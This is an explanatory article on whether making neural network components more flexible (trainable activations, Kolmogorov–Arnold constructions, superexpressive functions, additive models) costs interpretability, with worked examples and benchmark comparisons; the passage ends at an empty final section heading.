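# Expressive power and interpretability when neural network components are made more flexible

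## What expressive power and interpretability mean for a network component

A neural network is a function built from many simple functions. Its designers choose which kinds of simple function to use and how to connect them. Training then sets the numbers inside the network, of which there may be a handful or many billions. Designers can make the pieces more flexible, so that a network of a given size can compute more things, or keep them plain, in the hope that people can work out what the trained network does. How far these aims conflict depends partly on what counts as flexible and what counts as an explanation, though many researchers treat them as opposed. Both questions are easiest to approach first in a network small enough to compute by hand.

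### A network with two inputs

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Kang, in *L2 deep feedforward networks*, a set of university lecture slides, works through a network that computes it. The network has two *units*. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, called a *weight*, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the *bias*. This sum is the unit's *pre-activation*. The unit then passes the sum through a nonlinear curve, its *activation function*. Here the curve is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. All the input weights are 1 and the two biases are 0 and −1, so:

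h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | Pre-activations | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

ReLU changes only one number in this table, the −1 in the top row, but without it the network would output 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 0. Changing the weights would not help, because no weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant computes XOR. With ReLU, one sentence can explain the whole network: it counts the ones and subtracts two for each one after the first.

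Units that take the same inputs side by side form a *layer*. *Width* is the number of units in a layer and *depth* is the number of layers. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. The *feed-forward layer* then transforms each token's representation, a long list of numbers, separately from the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this layer as

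W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the token's representation, W₁ and W₂ are tables of input and output weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases and σ is the activation function. This is the XOR network's formula with bigger tables. The computer scientist Mark Oskin works mainly on a model of the same shape as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. According to Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, each representation in it has 768 numbers and each of the twelve feed-forward layers has 3,072 units. That makes nearly 37,000 units, and one sentence no longer covers them.

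### What a network can represent and what training finds

The *expressive power* of a network is the range of functions that a network of its form can represent or closely approximate. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines model A as more expressive than model B if A can approximate every function that B can. By this definition, a layer of three ReLU units is more expressive than a layer of two, because setting the third unit's output weight to zero gives the smaller network. The definition does not rank two kinds of network if each can approximate functions that the other can't.

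Under the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as accurately as anyone likes, given enough units. The main condition, as *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) explains, is that the activation function must not be a polynomial. Plain ReLU units meet this condition. So the claim that a more flexible unit is "more expressive" is meaningful only at a fixed size, such as a fixed number of units or of *parameters* (the numbers that training sets). The theorem does not give the number of units needed. It also offers no method for finding good parameters, a limitation that *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses.

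The second gap appears even in XOR. Two hidden units are enough in principle, but *Neural Status Registers* (2020) cites a finding by Frankle and Carbin that training with two succeeds only from lucky starting weights, and that extra units greatly raise the chance of success. Even successful training does not always produce the solution above. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes repeated training runs on XOR with two ReLU units, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The runs produced six qualitatively different solutions, so knowing the form of even such a small network is not enough to know how it computes its answer.

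Transformers show the same gap at a larger scale. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), ordinary training on multi-digit multiplication settled on weights that lacked the necessary links between distant digits and that no small adjustment would improve. Adding a training signal that made the model predict the running sum enabled it to learn multiplication. Extra flexibility may therefore help by making a good solution easier to find, even when a plainer network could already represent that solution. A better test score alone does not show whether the flexibility helped in this way or let the network represent something new.

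### Three ways to add flexibility

One way to make a network component more flexible is to train the shape of its activation function along with the weights. PReLU is a version of ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs. A single PReLU unit with weights 1 and −1 and a negative-input slope of −1 outputs |x₁ − x₂|, which is XOR. *PReLU* (2024) reports training such units with 3 parameters, compared with 8 for a two-layer network. With inputs coded as 0 and 1, some starting weights led training to the AND function instead.

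A designer can also use a richer kind of unit, such as one that combines two pre-activations, whereas an ordinary unit applies a nonlinear function to one. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) introduces units that imitate logical operations. One imitates XNOR, the negation of XOR, and solves the XOR problem without a hidden layer. The remaining option, by far the most common, is to leave the units unchanged and add more of them, making the network wider or deeper.

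Of these solutions to XOR, the PReLU unit is arguably the easiest to explain, even though its activation function is more flexible than ReLU. It measures how far apart the two inputs are. This small example proves nothing about language models, but it shows that a more flexible component can make the whole network's explanation shorter.

### How long an explanation has to be

*Interpretability*, for a network or one of its parts, is how far a person can state correctly what it computes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this into an optimisation problem. Among all explanations that are faithful, meaning that they reproduce each component's behaviour to within a chosen tolerance, they prefer the shortest. Their formula for length has three terms:

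L = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L(int)

L(D) is the description length of the wiring diagram, Σ L(f) is the total description length of the components f, and L(int) is the length of the description needed to translate the components into terms that a person already understands.

To compare kinds of network, it helps to split the wiring term again, into the number of parts and the way they combine. A thousand parts can be studied one at a time if their outputs add up, but if the parts multiply or feed into one another, the effect of each depends on the others. *Explanation complexity* then covers how many parts there are, how complicated each one is, and how they combine.

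These quantities trade off against each other. Breaking a complicated component into simple ones makes each easier to describe but enlarges the diagram, and Gauderis and colleagues warn that nobody can follow all the interactions in an exponentially large diagram. A richer unit moves complexity from the wiring into the unit. The formula doesn't determine whether the total rises or falls.

A description that is short in bits may still be hard for a person to follow, which is why the formula has its last term. It also matters whether the description is of the parameters or of the computation they carry out. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for a short description of the parameters that matter on a given input, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for a short description of their computation.

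### Units that respond to several things

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the network into parts. The obvious part is the single unit, and it often turns out to be a poor choice, because many units are *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French.)

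Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example that fits on a sheet of paper. A layer of two units has to store three features. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer holds the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature can be recovered by multiplying the layer's two numbers by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adding the results and applying ReLU.

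If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the output is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come back at half strength. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel to (0, 0). The layer also holds (0, 0) when no feature is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

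The first unit takes a nonzero value for all three features, so anyone who looked at it alone and labeled it a detector of one feature would be wrong.

However, polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. If two units store one feature each, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If it is correct, a wider layer should reduce the overlap between feature directions, which experiments on wide transformers can test.

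### Four measures and their blind spots

No single number captures explanation complexity. Researchers use several partial ones, and each can improve while the network becomes no easier to understand.

*Circuit size* is the number of components in a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The number depends heavily on the counting rule. Oskin scored components by how much each one pushes the model towards or away from the token it predicts. One prediction depends on 3,000 to 200,000 components, varying by model, when measured against the total of all pushes in both directions, but only on dozens when measured against the net push. In Oskin's main model, 53 components account for 90 percent of a prediction, and 8 are enough to produce it with everything else at that position switched off. Circuit sizes are comparable only if they were counted by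 the same rule, and even then they don't reflect how complicated the individual components are.

Researchers can check whether a short formula fits the learned curves in a network that has them. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried fitting six simple functions to each, including a straight line, a cubic and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). They counted a fit as good if it explained more than 99 percent of the curve's variation. As they acknowledge, almost any smooth curve looks like a cubic over a short enough range, so a good fit does not show that the network has learned a law of that form. They also tested each curve separately, which does not show how thousands of them combine.

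A third measure is *agreement between weights and behaviour*. Oskin predicted from a unit's weights which K tokens should activate it most, then substituted tokens into real text to see which K actually did. The score is the overlap between the lists, corrected for chance:

(overlap − K/V) / (1 − K/V)

The overlap is the share of the K tokens that appear on both lists, and V is the number of candidate tokens. For K = 8 and V = 512, the main model's overlap was 58.9 percent. For K = 256 it was below chance, so reporting only the K = 8 result would make the model look far more interpretable than reporting only the K = 256 result.

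A worse problem is that a network that represents less can be easier to read. Oskin trained eight copies of this model, and three of them trained badly. On a variant of the legibility score that doesn't correct for chance, the five good copies scored between 33.6 and 38.4 percent and the three bad ones between 40.7 and 49.2 percent. A legibility score therefore means little without a measure of the model's quality.

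*Human tests* come closest to the definition of interpretability. Typically, people look at examples that strongly activate a unit and then pick which of two new examples will also activate it. People who choose correctly can predict when the unit is active, usually at extreme activations. They may still not know what the unit contributes to the output, and scores depend on who takes the test and how hard the choices are.

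### The trade-off as a question

Gambhir and colleagues state the usual view that interpretable models are less expressive. On a chart of models, they place Newton's law of gravity, which has one adjustable constant, near the interpretable end and transformers near the expressive end, but they warn that the ranking is subjective.

Part of this trade-off follows from their choice of terms. They compare interpretability to the length of a model's description and write that "an unknown or highly complex model is, by definition, uninterpretable", so any family of models broad enough to include very complex functions must include uninterpretable ones. Training need not pick one of them, because by the inclusion definition the more expressive family still contains close approximations to every simple function that the smaller family could reach.

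Their definition largely excludes this possibility because it ties interpretability mainly to a model's form, not to its trained parameter values. That suits a physicist deciding which formula to fit, but it is less useful to someone who already has a trained network, where what a unit computes depends on those values. For example, a PReLU unit whose slope for negative inputs is −1 computes an absolute value.

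The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that the trade-off is necessary. Whether it holds for a given component is better measured than assumed. If a component becomes more expressive and the trained network performs as well as before, the test is whether a faithful explanation of the network gets longer. If it does, the next step is to find out whether there are more parts, each part is more complicated, or the parts combine in more complicated ways.

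## Kolmogorov's theorem and activation functions that can fit anything

A network with few components, combined only by addition, keeps two of the three parts of explanation complexity small, so the total depends mainly on the third, which is how complicated each component is. Mathematicians have studied the extreme case, in which a component can be any continuous curve, and found that a small, fixed number of such curves is enough to represent every continuous function.

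### Curves and addition are enough

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables are not combinations of continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this in 1957. Later that year Andrey Kolmogorov proved much more: continuous functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough for any number of inputs. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, give the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem in essentially this form, for inputs between 0 and 1:

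f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ Φᵢ( φᵢ₁(x₁) + … + φᵢₙ(xₙ) ), with i running from 1 to 2n + 1

Each *inner function* φ takes one input. For n inputs, each term of the formula adds up n inner functions and applies an *outer function* Φ to the sum. The formula has 2n + 1 terms, so it uses n(2n + 1) inner functions and 2n + 1 outer ones. For two inputs, that is 10 inner and 5 outer functions, and for four inputs it is 36 inner and 9 outer.

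Some functions are easy to write this way. The product of two numbers is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

which needs only straight lines as inner functions and two parabolas as outer ones. But these lines suit multiplication and may not suit anything else. In Kolmogorov's theorem the same inner functions work for every f, and only the outer functions change.

Later mathematicians reduced the number of distinct curves further. In 1962 George Lorentz showed that all the terms can share one outer function, and in 1965 David Sprecher showed that shifted and scaled copies of one curve can replace all the inner functions. A continuous function of a hundred variables can therefore be written using two curves, constants and addition.

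### Why the inner functions are rough

The inner functions have to turn a point with several coordinates into single numbers that still identify the point's location. For two inputs, suppose the square of possible inputs is divided into 100 small squares. One inner function could be ten times the first decimal digit of x₁, and the other the first decimal digit of x₂. The point (0.37, 0.82) gives 30 + 8 = 38, and no other small square gives 38. The outer function can then return the approximate value of f in that square when its input is 38.

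Smooth curves can't keep the squares apart like this at ever finer scales. Close up, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line around any point where its slope is not zero. Suppose both inner functions are straight lines from 0 to 1. Their sum runs from 0 to 2 and covers a stretch of length 0.2 across each small square. A hundred such stretches can't fit into a length of 2 without overlapping, so different squares share the same numbers, and a finer grid makes the overlap worse. This is only a sketch, but Anatoli Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin proved the general result that inner functions that work for every f cannot all have continuous slopes. According to Noorizadegan and colleagues, Kolmogorov's own inner functions have no defined slope at any point. Later versions at best limit how steep the curves get.

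The digit functions above jump, which continuous functions cannot do. Kolmogorov's inner functions are staircases that climb steeply between steps, and each step contains smaller steps, without end. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kůrková, 1991) uses these staircases to explain why the formula needs 2n + 1 terms. A point that falls on a steep part gets a useless number, so the construction uses several staircases, shifted so that each coordinate of a point lands on a steep part in at most one of them. Each coordinate can therefore make at most one term wrong, so with two inputs at least three of the five terms are right.

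### The dispute over relevance

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed reading Kolmogorov's formula as a neural network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output). Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. Their longer report, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989), makes two objections. First, a network that learns from examples needs smooth functions, because otherwise noise in the input disrupts the output and the examples give little information about the points between them. Second, it needs units of a known form with adjustable parameters, but the form of the theorem's outer functions depends on f. Poggio and Girosi add that the outer function is at least as complex as f, measured by the bits needed to describe it.

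Kůrková replied that both objections apply only to exact representation. A network only needs to approximate its target, and rough curves are usually limits of smooth ones. A sum of shifted and stretched sigmoids, which have adjustable parameters, can approximate a staircase function to any accuracy. Replacing every curve in Kolmogorov's construction with such a sum gives a standard network with two hidden layers.

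This is correct as a point about approximation, but the number of parts is no longer small. Kůrková estimates that the first hidden layer needs nm(m + 1) units, where m grows with the accuracy required and with how abruptly f changes. For two inputs, m = 10 means 220 units and m = 100 means 20,200. The approximation theorist Allan Pinkus considers the number of units "exceedingly large" and the method inefficient. He also remarks in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999) that the theorem has had few, if any, direct applications.

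The roughness is hard to remove from the outer function too. Schmidt-Hieber (2020) points out in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth. The paper's modified theorem has an outer function that inherits the smoothness of f, and ReLU networks can approximate it well, but most of their layers are then used to approximate the inner function.

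### Activation functions for every purpose

Kůrková used an ordinary activation function and let the network grow, whereas in 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Pinkus kept the network small and designed an activation function for it. With two inputs, their network adds up the outputs of 11 units, each of which receives a weighted sum of 5 others. Changing only the weights and biases lets it approximate any continuous function to any accuracy.

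Their activation function is a single curve that contains a copy of every function on an infinite list. Pinkus starts from a list that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function of one variable, such as the polynomials with rational coefficients. The m-th copy lies between 4m and 4m + 2, and a unit retrieves it by shifting its input by 4m + 1. Two further units, operating where the curve is straight, remove the tilt and offset added when the copy was placed in the curve. Kolmogorov's theorem extends the method from one input to many.

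This function would look like an ordinary sigmoid, because it is smooth, always rises and levels off at 0 and 1. The copies have to be extremely flat for an endless list of them to fit within that shape. If the standard logistic curve sets the limit on steepness, as in Pinkus's example, the slope of the tenth copy is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers just below 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶, so a computer would store the tenth copy as a flat line. Pinkus calls such functions "unacceptably complex" and does not advocate using them.

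A complicated activation function is not essential, though. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved that sine and its inverse, arcsine, are enough. Yarotsky calls a set of activation functions *superexpressive* if a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function with them through changes to the weights alone. The proof is easiest to follow in a version that uses rounding down. It divides the inputs into N small boxes, numbers the boxes, and gives box number k the value

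fractional part of s × aₖ

where a₁ to a_N are numbers with no rational relation to one another. As s grows, each value runs from 0 to 1 over and over, like the hand of a clock, and the N clocks run at unrelated speeds. If s can be as large as necessary, the hands at some point come close to any chosen arrangement. A single weight can therefore set all N values at once.

The wait may be very long. If there are ten clocks and each hand has to be within 1 percent of a turn of its target in either direction, only about one arrangement in 10¹⁷ qualifies. Yarotsky calls the result purely theoretical and considers the search for s infeasible even for fairly small N.

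Later constructions give explicit network sizes. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues (2022) that has depth 11 and width 36d(2d + 1) for d inputs, or 360 for two inputs. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) shows that fixed-size networks with the same activation function can also match the slopes of sufficiently smooth functions.

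Yarotsky also proved that ReLU, tanh and the standard sigmoid are not superexpressive. In a fixed-size network with these activation functions, there is a maximum number of times the output can cross zero, whatever the weights (not counting stretches where it is exactly zero). A target function can cross zero any number of times, so these networks need more units to reach arbitrary accuracy.

### A dataset in one weight

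A much simpler example shows how one weight can hold so much. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, credits it to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. A classifier with one input x and one weight w answers + if sin(wx) is positive and − otherwise. The inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have the labels +, − and +. The weight 101π gets all three right:

| x | Label | wx | Whole number before π | sin(wx) |
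|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | + | 10.1π | 10, even | positive |
| 0.01 | − | 1.01π | 1, odd | negative |
| 0.001 | + | 0.101π | 0, even | positive |

The sine is positive if the number of whole πs in its argument is even and negative if it is odd. Multiplying by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 moves the decimal point, so each input puts a different digit of 101 in the ones place, which determines the sign. The last digit is always 1, which keeps the sine from being zero. The other digits are the labels, read from right to left, with 0 for + and 1 for −.

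Anyone can therefore write down the weight for a longer list without training. For the labels −, +, −, −, + at inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, the weight is 11011π. For a thousand labels, it is π times a number of up to 1,001 digits, and the smallest input has a thousand decimal places.

The formula fits the examples perfectly, but that gives no reason to trust it on other inputs. With w = 101π, the classifier's answer changes nine times between x = 0.01 and x = 0.1, although the data contain no examples between those points.

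Burges uses the example to show that the number of parameters can be a poor measure of a model's capacity. The usual measure in learning theory is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of classifiers can give every possible combination of labels. This one-parameter family has infinite VC dimension, but no weight gives the labels +, +, −, + to the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The labels at 1 and 2 require w, after subtracting multiples of 2π, to lie between 0 and π/2. The label at 3 raises the lower limit to π/3, and every w in that range gives a negative label at 4. The sine classifier can therefore store any list of labels only if the inputs are suitable. Yarotsky's construction avoids this limitation by first converting the box numbers into the unrelated numbers a₁ to a_N.

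### Where the information goes

For any fixed activation function, a network with ten 32-bit weights can compute at most 2³²⁰ different functions, because its weights hold 320 bits in total. There are 2³²¹ ways to assign binary labels to 321 inputs, so the network cannot fit all of them. The theorems about fixed-size networks avoid this limit only because they allow weights with any number of digits.

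*NeuronSeek* (2025) makes a similar point about memory, noting that in one such construction the number of parameters stays the same but a parameter grows as the error falls. The paper offers a construction that also limits the size of the parameters. The counting argument still applies, because a number between 0 and 1 can need more and more decimal places. Another option is to put the information in the input. According to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, Bournez and colleagues (2025) built a fixed ReLU network that can approximate any continuous function if its input includes an encoded description of that function.

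The sine classifier would be among the simplest models by a count of parts or parameters. It would also score perfectly on a test of whether a short formula fits its curve, since its curve is a sine. Description length in bits, the measure Gauderis and colleagues use, is less likely to make such a model look simple, because it includes the digits of the weight. Someone who has read the formula still cannot say which inputs get which labels without working through those digits.

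How long an explanation of the classifier's answers must be depends on the labels. If all thousand labels are −, the weight is π times the number written as 1,001 ones, and "every example is negative" explains the answers on the data. If the labels follow no pattern, no faithful account of those answers can be much shorter than the list of labels, and a plain network that fits the same labels would be no easier to summarise. A classifier with few parts therefore doesn't always have a short explanation, and packing unrelated facts into a single number can make an explanation harder to find.

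### Whether training finds such weights

The existence of such weights does not mean that training produces them. One reason for doubt is how abruptly they have to change. In the sine example, changing the third label from + to − changes the weight given by the digit rule from 101π to 1101π. Pinkus presents a theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli about methods without such jumps, in which the parameters depend continuously on the target function. For functions of n inputs with m bounded derivatives, any such method with d parameters has a worst-case error of at least

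C × d^(−m/n)

where C does not depend on d. With four inputs and one derivative, halving this lower limit takes 16 times as many parameters, whichever activation function the network uses. A fixed-size network can beat the limit only if its weights sometimes jump when the target barely changes. Pinkus cautions that practical training methods are often iterative and need not be continuous in this sense, so the theorem doesn't rule out such weights in a trained network.

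There is also some evidence that networks with superexpressive activation functions can be trained in practice. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* cites work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that did so with fixed-size networks and an adjustable version of such a function. Training could succeed whether the weights encode the data digit by digit or follow a simpler pattern, so finding out which would require examining the trained weights.

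The same question arises in a milder form for networks modelled on Kolmogorov's formula. Both Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the design in Sun, Wei and colleagues (2020), *Scalable Partial Explainability in Neural Networks via Flexible Activation Functions*, learn smooth inner curves from data, so the exact theorem does not apply to them. How complicated these curves become depends on the data, the training and the limits the designer sets.

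## Additive models and the 2020 Gaussian-process network

The simplest model made of learned curves leaves out Kolmogorov's outer functions and keeps a single sum, with one curve for each input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Statisticians call this a *generalised additive model*, or additive model for short. Each curve shows how much its input adds to the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. With ten inputs, anyone can print the ten curves, read one height off each and add the heights to get the model's prediction. If the model predicts a probability p, the sum usually gives log(p/(1 − p)) instead, because a sum can be any number but a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

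### One curve for each input

The curves can come from almost any method that fits a function of one number. Older additive models use splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, fitted with a penalty for roughness. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) goes through the inputs in turn, fitting a small decision tree on each input to the remaining error and adding the result to that input's curve. *Neural additive models*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, give each input its own small neural network and add up the outputs.

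Such a subnetwork may have thousands of parameters, but nobody needs to understand them. It takes one number and returns one number, so a plot over the range of its input fully describes it. Making the subnetworks more flexible can make these curves more complicated, but it doesn't add parts to the explanation or change how the parts combine.

The price is that some functions are out of reach however complicated the curves are. In any additive model of two inputs,

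f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0)

because both sides equal f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). For XOR the left side would have to be 0 and the right side 2.

### Pairs of inputs

The usual remedy is to add a function of two inputs for some or all pairs. Each one can be drawn as a coloured map with one input along each side. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, so with every pair included, the model has 10 curves and 45 maps. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs. Including every triple of ten inputs would add another 120 functions, and a function of three inputs can't be drawn as a single flat map.

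What the surfaces buy depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several models on six datasets. These are the average errors on two of them (root mean squared error, lower is better):

| Model | California Housing | Bikeshare |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 |
| EBM, curves and surfaces | 0.462 | 49.4 |
| Single decision tree | 0.720 | 58.6 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 |

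XGBoost adds up many decision trees that each use several inputs, and it serves here as the black box, a model nobody can follow by inspection. On Bikeshare, which records bicycle rentals, surfaces halve the additive model's error, and without them it does worse than even a single tree. Koike attributes this to strong interactions between the inputs. For example, if commuters rent many bikes at 8 a.m. on working days but not at weekends, adding one curve for the hour to another for the day can't express that pattern. On Adult, a set of census records, surfaces only raise the EBM's score from 0.928 to 0.929. This score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

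Koike also doubts that people can read the surfaces that EBMs and similar models learn, because their irregular contours and sharp local bumps are hard for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative limits each component to one smooth hill or valley over two inputs, described by eight numbers: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. On Titanic passenger data, three such components are enough for an intelligible model. One raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, one lowers it for adults in third class, and one raises it a little for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the three contributions and a constant add up to about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 percent chance of survival.

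With 15 of these components, the error is 66.0 on Bikeshare and 0.589 on California Housing. The restricted model is less accurate than an EBM with surfaces, though on Bikeshare it still beats the EBM without them. Koike bases the argument on how the plots look and did not test whether readers find the hills easier to understand.

### Accuracy against black-box models

Much of the evidence that additive models give up little accuracy comes from Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven additive models with seven other methods, five of which were black boxes, including XGBoost and an ordinary neural network. The comparison used 68,500 training runs on 20 tabular datasets, which have a row for each case and a column for each input. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability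 on such data.

The EBM did less well in a larger comparison, *TabArena* (2025), which rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess and treats each dataset as a match between every two methods. After tuning, and with several versions of each model combined, the EBM scored 1292, LightGBM (a relative of XGBoost) 1532 and a neural network called RealMLP 1569. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 240 points means that the EBM should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so small but consistent differences in error can produce large gaps in rating. The EBM also did worse than LightGBM on a measure that includes size. On average, the best method for a dataset had an error 14.4 percent below the EBM's and 8.3 percent below LightGBM's.

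An additive model can do better than this. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built one from splines at three levels of detail, with a term for every pair of inputs. On 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression (predicting a number) and 7th of 32 in classification. Leaving out the pair terms made it worse, while adding terms for triples did not significantly improve it in early experiments. These ranks are compatible with the TabArena result, since a method can finish in the top third when some of the others are weak and still usually do worse than the best ones.

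*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and on those with more inputs, though their advantage shrank over the years.

Less flexibility can even help a model predict on unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a connected region from each dataset, choosing it so that a simple model trained on the rest would predict it badly. They trained their additive model and LightGBM on the remaining data and tested both on the removed region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. Its average advantage was 0.25 in R², the share of variation that a model explains, but two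 datasets account for more than half of that, and the median is only about 0.12. The comparison also excludes 18 other datasets, most because neither model could predict the removed region at all.

Black-box models have meanwhile improved. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained for use on new tables, hold the top places in the TabArena leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reports. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, wins about 95 percent of its comparisons with the other 98 methods. Older findings that additive models roughly match boosted trees therefore no longer show that additive models match the best available method.

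### What readers make of the curves

An additive model is easy to read only if its curves are. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people how much mental effort various plots took, on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 plots came from three types of additive model, and the researchers removed all labels so that only the shape mattered. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of *kinks*, meaning peaks and troughs:

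effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

This formula accounts for 86.4 percent of the variation in the ratings. Because of the logarithm, the first few kinks add the most predicted effort. A curve with 4 kinks has a predicted effort of 3.9, and one with 50 has 7.1. People rated how hard the plots felt, not how well they understood them, though a preliminary analysis found that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort. The formula also applies to a single plot, so it doesn't include the effort of keeping ten in mind.

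In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tested whole models and measured understanding more directly. Each of their 398 participants studied one of three explanations of house prices, based on up to 12 inputs: a linear model, drawn as a chart with a single multiplier for each input; a full additive model, drawn as a grid of curves; or a hybrid that kept curves only where they helped accuracy most and used multipliers elsewhere. Participants first tried to reproduce the charts from memory. They then saw the charts again and answered what-if questions, such as how much the price would change if one input went from a to b.

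The full additive model, which was the most flexible, took longest to read, and people reproduced it least accurately from memory. However, when they had the plots in front of them, they answered the what-if questions best with this model, followed by the hybrid and then the linear model. Its interpretability relative to the other models therefore depended on whether people could see the plots.

Part of that advantage may come from the charts. Participants could read both heights directly from a curve but had to multiply to use a linear weight, and some complained about the arithmetic. The participants were also unusually good with graphs, since most of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey failed the screening test.

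Some of the full additive model's complexity was unnecessary on the house-price data, since the hybrid was about as accurate. People also read the hybrid as quickly as the linear model and remembered it equally well. The additive model's flexible curves brought no gain on another set of house prices, from Ames, Iowa, where the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate.

### Different curves, same predictions

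Even a readable curve may not be the only one that fits. Suppose that two inputs, such as the floor area of a house and its number of rooms, always rise and fall together in the data, so that after rescaling x₁ = x₂. Then for any function h,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − h(x₂)]

The model on the right makes the same prediction as the model on the left for every house in the data, but its two plots can look completely different from the other model's. If h has 50 kinks, both curves may have 50 kinks too. Real inputs are rarely identical, but strongly correlated inputs leave nearly as much freedom in the shape of the curves, and models that differ in this way can be almost equally accurate.

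Surfaces add another source of ambiguity, even when the inputs are unrelated. Subtracting any function of x₁ from the curve for x₁ and adding it to a surface that involves x₁ leaves every prediction unchanged. A convention for dividing the total between curves and surfaces can remove this ambiguity, but correlated inputs remain a problem.

The fitting method affects which curves people see. In one example from Kruschel and colleagues' study of kinks, three additive models fitted to the same dataset produced curves with 6, 4 and 50 kinks for the same input. The example does not establish that the three models were equally accurate, but it shows how much the curve can depend on the method. Each curve faithfully explains its own model, but the plot cannot show whether the same relationship holds for actual houses or patients.

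### Rudin's argument and its limits

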